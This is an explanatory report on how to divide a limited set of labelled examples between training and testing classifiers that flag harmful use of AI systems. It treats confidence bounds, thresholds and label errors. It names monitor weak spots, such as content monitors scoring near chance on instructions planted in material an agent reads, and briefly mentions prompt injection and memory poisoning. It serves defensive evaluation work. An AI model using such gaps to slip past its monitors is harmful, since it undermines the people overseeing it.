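# Dividing a fixed set of labelled examples between training a harmful-content classifier and testing it

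## The labelled pool and the two jobs it has to do

A misuse classifier is a model that scores text passing through an AI system for harmfulness and flags it when the score is high enough. Companies that run chatbots and coding agents use these classifiers to catch people who want help with weapons, hacking or other serious harm. To build one, a developer needs examples that somebody has labelled as harmful or benign. The developer trains the classifier on some of them and uses the rest to measure how often the finished classifier is wrong. An example used for training is not available for testing, so if the number of labelled examples is fixed, the developer has to decide how many to use for each.

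### Where the labels come from

Some misuse classifiers score the user's request, some the reply, and some both. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a system at the AI company Anthropic with one classifier for prompts and another that rescores the reply at every token (a word or piece of a word) and cuts the reply off once the score passes a set level. A probe, which needs less computation, is a very small classifier that works on the internal numerical states the main model computes anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes for Google's Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

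A project's labelled pool is all the examples, harmful and benign, available to it. Experts write or label some of them, as cybersecurity specialists did for Kramár and colleagues' short attack prompts and for a set of awkward benign ones, such as a request to explain how a famous data breach happened. Red-teamers, who attack the system so that its makers can fix it, supply others. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers for one of the evaluations in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Language models can generate far more. Sharma and colleagues had a model write queries and answers for each topic on a list of permitted and forbidden topics, then translated and paraphrased the results to produce more examples. For ordinary harmless text, Kramár and colleagues used real user traffic with the personal details removed, while Sharma and colleagues collected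 theirs from contractors.

A language model can also do the labelling, which is how Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) got over a million labelled pieces of conversation for *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. Expert labels are much harder to get. Anthropic ran into this when it worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to build a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons. The agency could not share classified information and the company could not share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on prompts generated from the agency's examples. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, there were more than 300 of these prompts, and the agency checked the classifier's verdicts on them.

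Besides the secrecy, expert review is slow and experts disagree. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses 180 harmful goals reviewed by experts, who agreed only partly on chemistry and explosives. For *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) had two AI safety experts review prompts independently and required them to agree on every prompt labelled harmful or borderline. Their set contained 990 plain prompts before they added disguised versions. Pools of a few hundred expert-checked harmful examples are normal, and at that size dividing them between training and testing starts to cause problems.

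### Two error rates and a threshold

A misuse classifier's miss rate is the share of harmful examples it fails to flag, and its false-alarm rate is the share of benign examples it flags. The classifier gives each example a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which an example is flagged. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

A classifier's miss rate is of little use without its false-positive rate, and vice versa. One of Kramár and colleagues' probes flagged none of the benign prompts in a test on extremely long inputs, but it missed 88% of the attacks placed in long inputs. When they changed how the probe combined its scores across the text, it missed none of those attacks but flagged 44% of the benign prompts.

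Almost all traffic is harmless, so even a small false-alarm rate annoys many people. Developers therefore set the threshold by deciding how many false alarms they will accept. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic over a month. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a miss.

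A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many harmful and benign examples were in the test set. Anthropic reported that its nuclear classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures are consistent only if roughly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, a far higher share than in real use. If the test set was not much larger than 300 prompts, only about 80 were benign, which is too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of zero from one of 0.1%.

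Each rate is also estimated from its own kind of example. Only harmful examples help estimate the miss rate, so adding benign ones does not make that estimate more precise. Harmful examples are usually scarcer, so most of the calculations for splitting the pool concern them.

### Training, validation and test sets

The training set consists of the examples from which the classifier learns its parameters. Error measured on those same examples would be far too low. For example, a classifier that stores every harmful prompt in its training set and flags only exact copies has a miss rate of zero on the training set and close to 100% on new prompts.

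Real classifiers do the same thing to a lesser degree. In *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, Raschka (2018) trained a simple classifier on larger and larger subsets of 3,500 images of handwritten digits and tested each version on 1,500 other images. As the subsets grew, accuracy on the training images fell and accuracy on the new images rose. Training accuracy therefore overstates accuracy on new examples most when the training set is small, as it usually is when experts supply the labels.

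Developers usually train several versions of a classifier, with different designs and settings, and they also need to choose a threshold. The examples they use to make these choices form the validation set. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. The lowest of 100 errors is partly due to luck, so that version's validation error is also too optimistic, though much less so than its training error.

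The developer keeps the test set out of all training and model selection and uses it only to estimate error. Some writers swap the names "validation" and "test". For short attack prompts, Kramár and colleagues had 1,928 examples for training, 483 for validation and 918 for testing.

It is easy to end up using a test set for validation. Cunningham and colleagues did this in one comparison, where they combined pairs of classifiers and chose the weights that gave the lowest attack success on the test set. The effect was probably small, because equal weights did almost as well for the best pair, but the resulting figure no longer measures performance on data kept out of tuning.

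### A hundred harmful examples

Suppose a developer has 100 harmful examples and has already chosen the classifier's design and threshold, so every example held out from training can be used for testing. Moving one example from training to test makes the classifier slightly worse but improves the estimate of its miss rate slightly.

With a 90/10 split, the classifier learns from 90 examples and is tested on 10, so the measured miss rate can only be a multiple of 10%. If the true miss rate is 10%, the test will show no misses about 35% of the time, one miss 39% of the time, and two or more 26% of the time. The developer sees only one of these results and can't tell whether it was a lucky one.

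With a 50/50 split, each test example changes the measured miss rate by two percentage points. If the true miss rate is again 10%, the measured rate will fall between 4% and 16% about nine times in ten. That is still a rough estimate, but a bad classifier can no longer easily pass the test. The table gives the chance that a test finds no misses.

| True miss rate | 10 test examples | 50 test examples |
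|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 8% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 11% | 0.001% |

A classifier that misses one harmful request in five has about a one-in-nine chance of a perfect score on ten examples. (The formulas that turn a test result into a defensible claim come in the next section.)

Getting the better test means training the classifier on 50 harmful examples instead of 90. How much worse this makes the classifier depends on the task, and sometimes the difference is very small. Raschka tried both ratios on a classic set of 150 iris flowers, repeating each split 50 times at random. Training on half the flowers gave an average accuracy of 95%, and training on nine tenths gave 96%. Individual results varied much more with the nine-tenths split, which left only 15 flowers for each test. But irises are easy to classify, and a smaller training set may reduce accuracy much more for a classifier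 that must tell an attack from a security lesson.

### What independence means

The percentages in the table assume that the test examples are independent. Each one must be drawn separately from the traffic that the classifier will have to judge, and must be unrelated to the other test examples and to anything in the training set. Ten rewordings of one prompt don't meet this assumption, and they give the developer little more information than a single prompt would.

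Keeping the test set unrelated to the training set can mean discarding most of it. Kramár and colleagues built their long attack prompts by placing short harmful requests inside large bodies of code. When they checked 2,147 of these prompts, 1,711 contained a request that also appeared in the training data, and removing them left 436. For their red-teaming exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues instead tested only on the work of red-teamers whose exchanges had never gone into training. This guards against overlap in an attacker's habits, which can carry over between prompts that share no sentences.

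The requirement that examples come from the traffic the classifier will judge is even harder to meet. Generated prompts about nuclear weapons reflect what the generating model tends to write, and real users may phrase things quite differently.

### Three errors that are easy to confuse

Even with an independent test set, "the classifier's error" can mean several things. In this report, N is the size of the whole pool and n is the number of examples used in training.

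- The trained classifier's error is the error rate of the one classifier that came out of training, measured over an unlimited supply of fresh examples.
- The method's average error at size n is what one would get by drawing many different training sets of n examples, training a classifier on each, and averaging their errors.
- The whole-pool error is the same average for training sets of size N, that is, the error the method would typically reach if it could learn from every example.

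Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, stress the difference between the trained classifier's error and the training method's average error, because papers often measure one and make claims about the other. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, point out that someone deploying a particular model wants to know that model's error, while a researcher comparing training methods may care more about the average.

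A held-out test set easily measures the trained classifier's error if it is large enough. The training method's average error across training sets is harder to measure. Luo and Barber proved that if one can only run the method and observe the results, without analysing how it works, one can conclude only a limited amount about its average error unless N, the total number of labelled examples, is many times larger than n, the number used for training. A developer who trains on 90 of 100 examples falls far short of that ratio.

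The gap between one classifier and the average varies between designs. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. For the most erratic design, the median run had a weighted test error of 0.076 and the best run, picked with hindsight, had 0.022. For a steadier design, the figures were 0.064 and 0.061. Different training examples would have added more variation.

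The whole-pool error, meaning the error of a classifier trained on all N examples, is usually lower than that of one trained on fewer, because more training data generally helps. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) applies this to cross-validation, which splits the pool repeatedly so that every example is used for testing. Each round trains on fewer than N examples, so the result usually overstates the whole-pool error. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) likewise treats cross-validation as estimating the method's average error at the reduced training size, rather than the error of any one model.

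Many developers would like to test a classifier first and then train a final one on the whole pool, which is called refitting. Raschka suggests doing so, but warns that the developer has by then "burned" the test set and can no longer measure the refitted model. In an invented example, a classifier trained on 50 harmful examples has a true miss rate of 14%. Classifiers trained by the same method average 12% at that size and would average 9% with all 100 examples. A test on the 50 held-out examples estimates the 14%. The refitted classifier probably does better, perhaps 8% or perhaps 11%, but no unused examples remain to check it, and the test result describes the first classifier, which nobody will deploy.

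## How many held-out examples an error claim needs

Suppose a developer tests a misuse classifier on 50 harmful examples and it misses one. The measured miss rate is 2%, but a classifier with a true miss rate of 5% would do at least this well more than a quarter of the time. The developer has to work out which true rates are compatible with the result before claiming anything about the true rate. The calculations below assume that the test examples are independent. If they are related, every claim is weaker by a factor called the design effect.

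The developer also has to decide what counts as an error. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own prompt-injection filter, which screens for malicious instructions planted in text that an AI system reads. The filter could allow a request, block it or refer it to a human. Its false-alarm rate was 11.70% if a referral counted as a flag and 1.51% if only a block did, a gap that a larger test set would not narrow.

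### The variance of a measured error rate

Let e be the true error rate and m the number of test examples. Each test example scores 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The average score over unlimited examples is e. Squaring 0 or 1 doesn't change it, so the average squared score is also e. The variance of one score is therefore e − e², or e(1 − e).

Variances of independent quantities add, so the number of errors in the whole test has variance m × e(1 − e). The measured error rate is the number of errors divided by m, and dividing a quantity by m divides its variance by m². The measured error rate therefore has variance e(1 − e)/m and standard deviation √(e(1 − e)/m).

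If the true error rate is 10%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points with 100 examples and about 1 point with 1,000. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many examples. If the true rate is 1%, the standard deviation with 100 examples is 1 point, as large as the rate. For small rates, the standard deviation as a share of the rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the expected number of errors. A test with 100 expected errors therefore measures the rate to within about 10% of its value, whether those errors come from 1,000 examples or 100,000.

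The pattern-recognition blog 37steps tabulates these standard deviations and recommends hundreds of test examples at the least, and preferably thousands.

### Why the normal interval fails when errors are few

The usual textbook interval is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, where the standard deviation is calculated using the measured rate in place of the unknown true rate e. The interval assumes that the measured rate follows a normal distribution, and it is supposed to contain e 95% of the time.

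If the classifier makes no errors on the test, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the interval has zero width. Ten correct answers out of ten would give an error rate of exactly 0%, with no margin of error. Tests often produce no errors when the true error rate is low. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) examines tests sized to give a margin of four percentage points. At a true rate of 1%, the normal interval contained that rate only 21.4% of the time. The standard planning formula gives a size of 24 trials in that case, and 24 trials at a 1% rate produce no errors 79% of the time.

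Larger tests can also give unreliable intervals. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, computed how often the 95% interval contains a true rate of 0.5%. The figure climbs to 94.5% at 591 trials and then drops to 79.2% at 592. About 15% of tests of this size have exactly one error. The interval from such a test ends just above 0.5% at 591 trials but just below it at 592, where it no longer contains the true rate.

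Textbooks try to avoid this by requiring a minimum number of expected errors; the minimum on 37steps is ten. But Brown and colleagues showed that the interval's true coverage can be as low as 92.6% with ten expected errors, and can be 87.5% with five. The developer also can't check whether the condition is met, because the expected number of errors depends on the error rate that the test is meant to measure.

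Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same weakness in evaluations of language models. They simulated 80,000 test results with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, averaged over all accuracies from 0 to 100%. Misuse classifiers have accuracies near one end of that range, where the normal interval is least reliable.

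### Exact and Wilson intervals

The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, uses the binomial distribution directly. To get an upper confidence bound, the developer calculates the chance that a classifier with a given error rate would make no more errors than the test found. The bound is the highest error rate for which this chance is at least 5%.

One miss in 50 examples is compatible with a true miss rate of 5%, because a classifier with that rate would have a 28% chance of missing at most one. That chance falls to 5% at a true miss rate of 9.1%, which is the 95% upper bound. Software can compute this bound directly as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and m − k, where k is the number of errors and m is the number of examples.

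Wilson's interval, from 1927, keeps the normal approximation but gives each candidate rate the standard deviation that the candidate itself implies. This removes the absurd result at zero errors. The one-sided upper bound is

(k + z²/2 + z√(k(m − k)/m + z²/4)) / (m + z²), with z = 1.645 for 95% confidence.

For one miss in 50 this gives 8.5%, close to the exact 9.1%. The normal method gives 5.3%.

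Statisticians disagree about whether to use the exact interval or Wilson's. Brown and colleagues call the exact interval "wastefully conservative", because it usually contains the true rate more often than the stated 95%, and they prefer Wilson's for small samples. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Wilson's, or a Bayesian interval. But *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) points out that some regulators require exact intervals because their coverage never falls below the stated level.

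Most of this debate concerns two-sided intervals, but a safety claim needs only an upper bound. Liu and Kott explain in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion* that a two-sided interval can miss the true value too often on one side and too rarely on the other, yet still have acceptable coverage overall. When they compared ten one-sided methods on samples of 30, only the exact method's coverage never fell below 95%.

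The exact bound seems the better default for a safety claim. If no misses turn up in 100 examples, the exact 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 3.0% and Wilson's is 2.6%. But a classifier with a true miss rate of 2.7% would get through 100 examples without a miss 6.5% of the time, so Wilson's bound would be too low more often than the 5% a 95% bound allows. A developer who wants to say "at most" can usually accept the slightly larger number. All the bounds below are exact.

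Shah and Shanian (2009), in *Hold-out Risk Bounds for Classifier Performance Evaluation*, applied both approaches to ordinary classifiers. One classifier made no errors on 107 glass samples, so the normal interval ran from 0 to 0, while the exact method gave an upper limit of 3.3%. Their other comparisons make the normal interval look worse than it is. For a 5% error rate on 200 examples, they report an interval from −41% to 51%, apparently because they forgot to divide the variance by the number of examples. The correct normal interval is about 2% to 8%.

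### The rule of three

When there are no errors, the exact bound has a simple formula. A classifier with error rate e gets one example right with probability 1 − e, and m independent examples right with probability (1 − e)^m. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/m).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small e the logarithm of 1 − e is close to −e. So m·e ≈ 3, and the upper bound is about 3/m.

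This rule of three is well known in medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch (1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the data were compatible with a rate as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100. Eypasch recommends the approximation for more than 30 cases, though it is still close at 20 (15%, compared with an exact 14%).

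If 10 of the 100 harmful examples in the previous section are held out and the classifier misses none of them, the result supports a claim that its miss rate is at most 26%. If 50 are held out and it misses none, the result supports a claim of at most 5.8%.

The 3 in the rule of three gives a one-sided 95% bound. A two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% above its upper end, so the 3 becomes 3.7. *MEMSAD* (2026), which tests a detector for text planted in an AI agent's memory, reports an interval of 0 to 0.4% after no false alarms on 1,000 benign examples, where the one-sided bound would be 0.3%. Both figures are correct, so a reader comparing two classifiers needs to know which kind of bound each developer used.

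An upper bound is also not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a cautious bound can backfire when someone uses it in a later calculation as if it were the expected rate. The alternative is a Bayesian estimate, which combines the data with a prior that describes how plausible each rate was beforehand. But when the test finds no errors, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. After 59 examples without a miss, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an average miss rate of 1.6%, and the Jeffreys prior, another standard "uninformative" choice, gives 0.8%, compared with an exact upper bound of 5%.

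### Test sizes for bounds of 5%, 1% and 0.1%

The table gives the smallest number of test examples for which the exact upper bound is no higher than the claim.

| Errors found | Claim: at most 5% | Claim: at most 1% | Claim: at most 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 | 7,752 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 | 10,511 |

Claiming a tenth of the error rate takes about ten times as many examples. Each extra error adds fewer examples than the initial 59 or 299, but the increase is still large. One error raises the requirement for a 1% claim by 174 examples.

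The developer should fix the number of test examples before looking at the result, because adding more after a miss gives the classifier a second chance to pass. Suppose the developer tests 299 examples, finds one miss, then tests another 174 and finds no more. The table allows a claim of 1% for one miss in 473 examples only if the developer planned to test 473 from the start. With the option to add examples, a classifier with a true miss rate of 1% would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

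The zero-error row needs the fewest examples to support a claim, but it also has the highest risk of failing a good classifier. A classifier with a true miss rate of 1% is far better than a 5% claim requires, yet it would miss at least one of 59 examples 45% of the time. To choose a row sensibly, the developer needs a power calculation, which finds the chance that a good classifier passes.

### The 10,000-character result

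Developers sometimes hear that a test needs 10,000 examples. A well-known source for this number is *What size test set gives good error rate estimates?* (Guyon, Makhoul and colleagues, 1998), a study of software that reads handwriting. For an expected error rate of around 1% and a test set of at least 10,000 statistically independent characters, it guarantees with 95% confidence that the true error rate is no worse than 1.25 times the rate measured for the best recogniser. It also guarantees that a difference between two recognisers is statistically significant if it is 0.3 times that measured rate.

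So if the best recogniser makes 100 errors in 10,000 characters, its true error rate is at most 1.25%, and a recogniser that makes 130 errors is significantly worse. The 1.25% bound is somewhat loose, since the exact bound for 100 errors in 10,000 independent trials is 1.18%.

The table's figure of 299 is smaller because it serves a different goal. A test of 299 examples without an error supports the claim that the error rate is below 1%, but it can't distinguish a rate of 0.5% from one of 0.01%. Guyon and colleagues wanted to estimate the rate to within about a quarter of its value, which requires seeing a fair number of errors. Their figure of 10,000 also assumes an error rate of 1%. Getting 100 misses takes only 1,000 harmful examples if the classifier misses 10% of them, but 100,000 if it misses 0.1%.

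They suggest collecting 100 characters from each of 100 writers. Characters from the same writer may not be independent, though, and neither may prompts from the same red-teamer.

### Separate budgets for harmful and benign examples

Only harmful examples count towards the miss rate, and only benign ones count towards the false-alarm rate, so m in the formulas above is the number of test examples in the relevant class, not the size of the whole test set. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026), a paper on security classifiers, likewise sets false-alarm rates using benign examples alone.

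Suppose a classifier makes no errors on a test set of 10,000 examples, of which 60 are harmful. The 9,940 benign examples support the claim that its false-alarm rate is at most 0.03%, but the 60 harmful ones support only the claim that its miss rate is at most 4.9%.

Anthropic's nuclear classifier shows the reverse problem. If it was tested on only about 80 benign prompts, zero false alarms give an upper bound of 3.7% on its false-alarm rate. Its measured miss rate of 5.2% corresponds to about a dozen misses among some 220 harmful prompts, which gives an upper bound on the miss rate of between 8% and 9%.

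A claim about one kind of harm can rely only on the test examples of that kind. Suppose a developer tests 300 harmful examples, 50 in each of six categories, and finds no misses. The developer can then claim, with 95% confidence, a miss rate of at most 1% on harmful requests with the same mix of categories. For any one category, such as chemical weapons, the bound is 5.8%. If the developer wants 95% confidence that all six category claims are true, each must hold with more than 99% confidence, which raises the bound for each category to 9.1%.

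Bowyer and colleagues likewise say that evaluators should treat sub-tasks separately instead of relying on the size of the whole benchmark. One of their examples is FrontierMath, which has about 300 mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three. Even three examples without an error would rule out only error rates above 63%.

A pooled miss rate can also hide a category in which the classifier fails. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on two threats to AI agents. In one, a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. In the other, someone plants instructions in material that the agent reads. On the planted instructions, monitors that judged the conversation's content scored 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while those that judged the agent's actions scored 0.99.

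### When harm is rare

A classifier with low error rates can still produce mostly false flags when harmful content is rare. Suppose that one item in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 90% of harmful items and raises false alarms on 0.1% of benign ones. In a million items, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 of the 999,900 benign ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore 90 out of about 1,090, or about 8%.

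Catching every harmful item would raise the precision only to 9%. To reach 50%, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.009%, and supporting that figure takes roughly 33,000 benign test examples with no false alarms. If the developer tested only 1,000 benign examples and saw no false alarms, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate would be 0.3%, and at that rate the precision would be just under 3%.

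Precision measured on a test set in which half the examples are harmful doesn't apply to this imaginary traffic, because the same classifier would score 99.9% on that test set. Pramod and colleagues avoid the F1 score, a common average of precision and recall, for this reason. They report how much harm a monitor catches when its false-alarm rate stays below 10%. This lets readers compare monitors, but a 10% rate would be far too high for the imaginary traffic. With 90% of harm caught, about one flag in 1,100 would be correct.

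### Setting the threshold on a finite validation set

So far the threshold has been fixed in advance. In practice the developer chooses it from validation examples, which adds uncertainty.

A developer who wants a false-alarm rate of 1% and has 1,000 benign validation examples can set the threshold at the tenth-highest score. Exactly 1% of those examples reach the threshold, but the share of all benign traffic that reaches it will be somewhat different, because another 1,000 examples would have had a different tenth-highest score.

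*FARE* (2026), a paper on catching companies that secretly swap one image generator for another, gives the exact distribution of the true false-alarm rate when the threshold is set at the r-th highest of m scores. If the examples are independent and no scores tie, the rate follows a beta distribution with parameters r and m + 1 − r. A theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance as a(1 − a)/(m + 2) for a target rate a. With a 1% target and 1,000 examples, the standard deviation is about 0.3 percentage points, and the true rate will lie between 0.48% and 1.70% in 95% of cases.

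Stricter targets need more data. *FARE* calculates that with 10,000 examples and a target of 0.1%, the rate Cunningham and colleagues aimed for, the true rate can plausibly be between 0.048% and 0.171%. The relative uncertainty is the same as in the previous case because ten examples are again at or above the threshold.

*Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) reports a watermark-detection experiment with 20 random splits of the data into 200 and 800 examples and a false-alarm target of 5%. The measured false-alarm rates ranged from 2.38% to 8.62%, with a mean of 4.84% and a standard deviation of 1.82 points. That standard deviation is close to the 1.7 points the formulas predict if the 200 were all unwatermarked examples for setting the threshold and the 800 were all unwatermarked test examples. The share of watermarked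 items that the detector caught had a standard deviation of 5.23 points.

With the threshold at the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores, the true false-alarm rate exceeds 1% nearly half the time. A developer who has promised to stay below 1% therefore needs a margin. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) shows how to choose that margin using the same binomial probabilities as in the table above. For 95% confidence with 1,000 examples, the threshold has to be at the fifth-highest score, with only four benign examples above it, and the classifier then misses more harmful content.

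*Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) explains that there is also a minimum number of benign examples. With fewer, even the highest benign score is too low a threshold to give the guarantee, so no score in the set will do. For a limit of 1% at 95% confidence, the minimum is 299, the same number as in the zero-error row.

A separate test set removes much of the difficulty because, once the threshold is fixed, the developer can measure the false-alarm rate on fresh benign examples and calculate an ordinary upper bound, however they chose the threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) assesses jailbreak detectors this way, comparing the target false-alarm rate with the rate on separate benign data. But the bound covers only the threshold that was tested. If the developer retrains the classifier and sets a new threshold, its false-alarm rate is uncertain again.

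### Wrong labels in the test set

All these calculations assume that the labels are right. Suppose a test set has 10,000 examples labelled benign, but 1% of them are actually harmful. The classifier flags 90% of harmful examples and 0.1% of benign ones, so it flags 90 of the 100 harmful examples and about 10 of the 9,900 benign ones. The developer counts all 100 as false alarms and reports a false-alarm rate of 1%, ten times the true rate. If the classifier were better at catching harmful examples, the reported rate would be even higher.

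Adding data with the same share of wrong labels only makes the developer more certain of an incorrect error rate. A claim of a 0.1% error rate requires that well under 0.1% of the examples labelled benign are actually harmful.

Few datasets are that clean. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, assembled 163,016 transcripts for training detectors of false statements by AI models. After filtering these extensively with language models, they estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong, with a 95% interval of 0.57% to 0.99%. They checked the labels against the judgement of another model, Claude Fable 5, so the estimate would not include mistakes that this model shared with the filters.

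Wrong labels also affect the measured miss rate. If 3 of 300 examples labelled harmful are really benign, a perfect classifier won't flag them, and they will count as misses. The upper bound on its miss rate is then 2.6% instead of 1%.

The developer does not need to check every label again. Of the 10,000 examples labelled benign, experts could review just the 100 apparent false alarms and remove the 90 that are harmful. Ten false alarms would remain among 9,910 examples, giving an upper bound of 0.17%. The developer should mix in some unflagged examples so that reviewers don't know which ones the classifier flagged, since they may otherwise be inclined to agree with it.

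This review can't recover harmful examples that both the labeller and the classifier labelled benign. Those examples are missing from the harmful test set, so the measured miss rate is lower than the true one. The risk is greatest when a language model supplied the labels and the classifier learned from similar labels.

Wrong labels in the validation set also distort the threshold. If 10 of 1,000 examples labelled benign are actually harmful and get the ten highest scores, a developer aiming for a 1% false-alarm rate will put the threshold at the lowest of those ten. Hardly any benign traffic will reach it, and the classifier will miss harmful content it could have caught without exceeding that rate. The method in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) corrects for this by choosing a lower threshold that still keeps the true false-alarm rate under its limit with high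 probability. The correction requires a good estimate of how many labels are wrong, which also takes expert time to get.

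## What studies of the best split ratio found, and why they disagree

Several papers offer a best ratio for dividing examples between training and testing, but they disagree even about the same problem. One such problem is linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. With ten weights to learn and 1,000 examples to split, the formula in *Optimal Ratio for Data Splitting* (Joseph, 2022) puts 24% of the examples in the test set. *Optimality of Training/Test Size and Resampling Effectiveness of Cross-Validation Estimators* (Afendras and Markatou, 2015) would put 50% there, and Dubbs (2021) would put 62%. With a million examples, the first two percentages stay the same and Dubbs's rises to 95%.

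The answers differ because each paper minimises a different quantity, not because any of them has made a mistake in the algebra. Most of the disagreement in the wider literature has the same cause. Some authors want the best possible model, others the most accurate error estimate, and others a compromise between the two.

### Choosing the best model

Much of the theory is about validation sets, which developers use to choose between versions of a model. They want the chosen version to have the lowest possible true error, so the measured error only has to be accurate enough to pick a good version.

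Kearns, in *A Bound on the Error of Cross Validation*, analysed this in the 1990s for a developer choosing how many parameters, d, a model should have. The developer trains one model for each d on n examples and keeps whichever makes the fewest errors on v validation examples. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the chosen model's true error is, with high probability, at most

min over d of [a(d) + √(d/n)] + √(log D / v),

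where D is the largest number of parameters tried.

- a(d) is the lowest error that any model with d parameters could reach. It falls as d grows.
- √(d/n) allows for overfitting, the gap between a model's error on its training examples and on new ones. The gap is widest with many parameters and few training examples.
- √(log D / v) allows for an unlucky choice. With few validation examples, a poor model may happen to score best, and the risk rises slowly with the number of models tried.

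Moving examples from training to validation increases the second term and reduces the third. To find the best balance, Kearns used an artificial problem in which each example is a number between 0 and 1. He divided this range into s equal segments, with the correct label alternating between positive and negative, so more segments make the target more complex. A model with s parameters can match the target exactly, which makes a(s) zero. The bound is then lowest when the ratio of validation to training examples is the cube root of (log N)/s.

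If the constants in the bound are set to 1, the best validation fraction for a pool of 10,000 examples is 0.52 for a target with 10 segments, 0.34 for one with 100 and 0.19 for one with 1,000. Kearns warns against taking these numbers literally, because the true constants are unknown. But in other problems too, a more complex target should need a larger share of the pool for training.

According to the formula, the choice of split matters much more with 500 segments than with 10. With 10, using 75% of the pool for validation instead of 52% raises the bound on the error only from 0.096 to 0.105. With 500, the best fraction is 23%, and using 75% raises the bound from 0.33 to 0.49, which is hardly better than guessing.

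Kearns then ran experiments with 5,000 examples, 30% of which had their labels flipped at random. With 10 segments, any validation fraction between 0.10 and 0.50 gave nearly the lowest error. With 100 segments, 0.50 was clearly too high. A fraction of about 0.10 did nearly best with 10, 100 and 500 segments. It makes sense that a small fraction is the safe choice, because the split matters most in problems that need a lot of training data.

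Kearns calls the held-out examples test data but uses them to choose the model, so the 10% is a validation fraction and is unrelated to how precisely the final error can be estimated. It was also 10% of 5,000 examples, or 500. The risk of an unlucky choice depends on the number of validation examples, not their share of the pool, so a developer with 100 harmful examples can't expect to choose a model as reliably with 10 of them.

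Amari, Murata and colleagues, in *Statistical Theory of Overtraining*, studied early stopping, another use of a validation set. Training adjusts a neural network's parameters gradually, and after a while the network may start fitting accidents of the training set, so that its error on new examples rises. Early stopping means checking the error on validation examples during training and keeping the version with the lowest error.

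For a network with p parameters and a large pool, they found that early stopping leaves an average excess error of

(2p − 1)/(4n) + 1/(4v)

above the lowest possible level, where error means a standard measure of how badly the predicted probabilities fit the labels. The first term is the cost of learning from only n examples, and the second is the cost of stopping at the wrong moment. The first has a far larger numerator when p is large, so nearly everything should go to training. The best validation fraction is about 1/√(2p), which is 7% for 100 parameters.

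Under the same theory, though, the developer would do better not to stop early. Training to the end on the whole pool leaves an excess error of p/(2N). With 100 parameters, early stopping with the ideal 7% held out for validation leaves an excess about 14% larger. Simulations with a 108-parameter network matched the theory when the pool had more than 30 examples per parameter. With fewer, early stopping helped a great deal, and the theory's formula for the size of the validation set still worked well. Classifiers trained on expert-labelled examples will usually have fewer than 30 per parameter, since a probe with 5,000 weights would need 150,000 examples to reach that ratio. The theory also assumes that the network can represent the true relationship exactly, which nobody can check for a misuse classifier.

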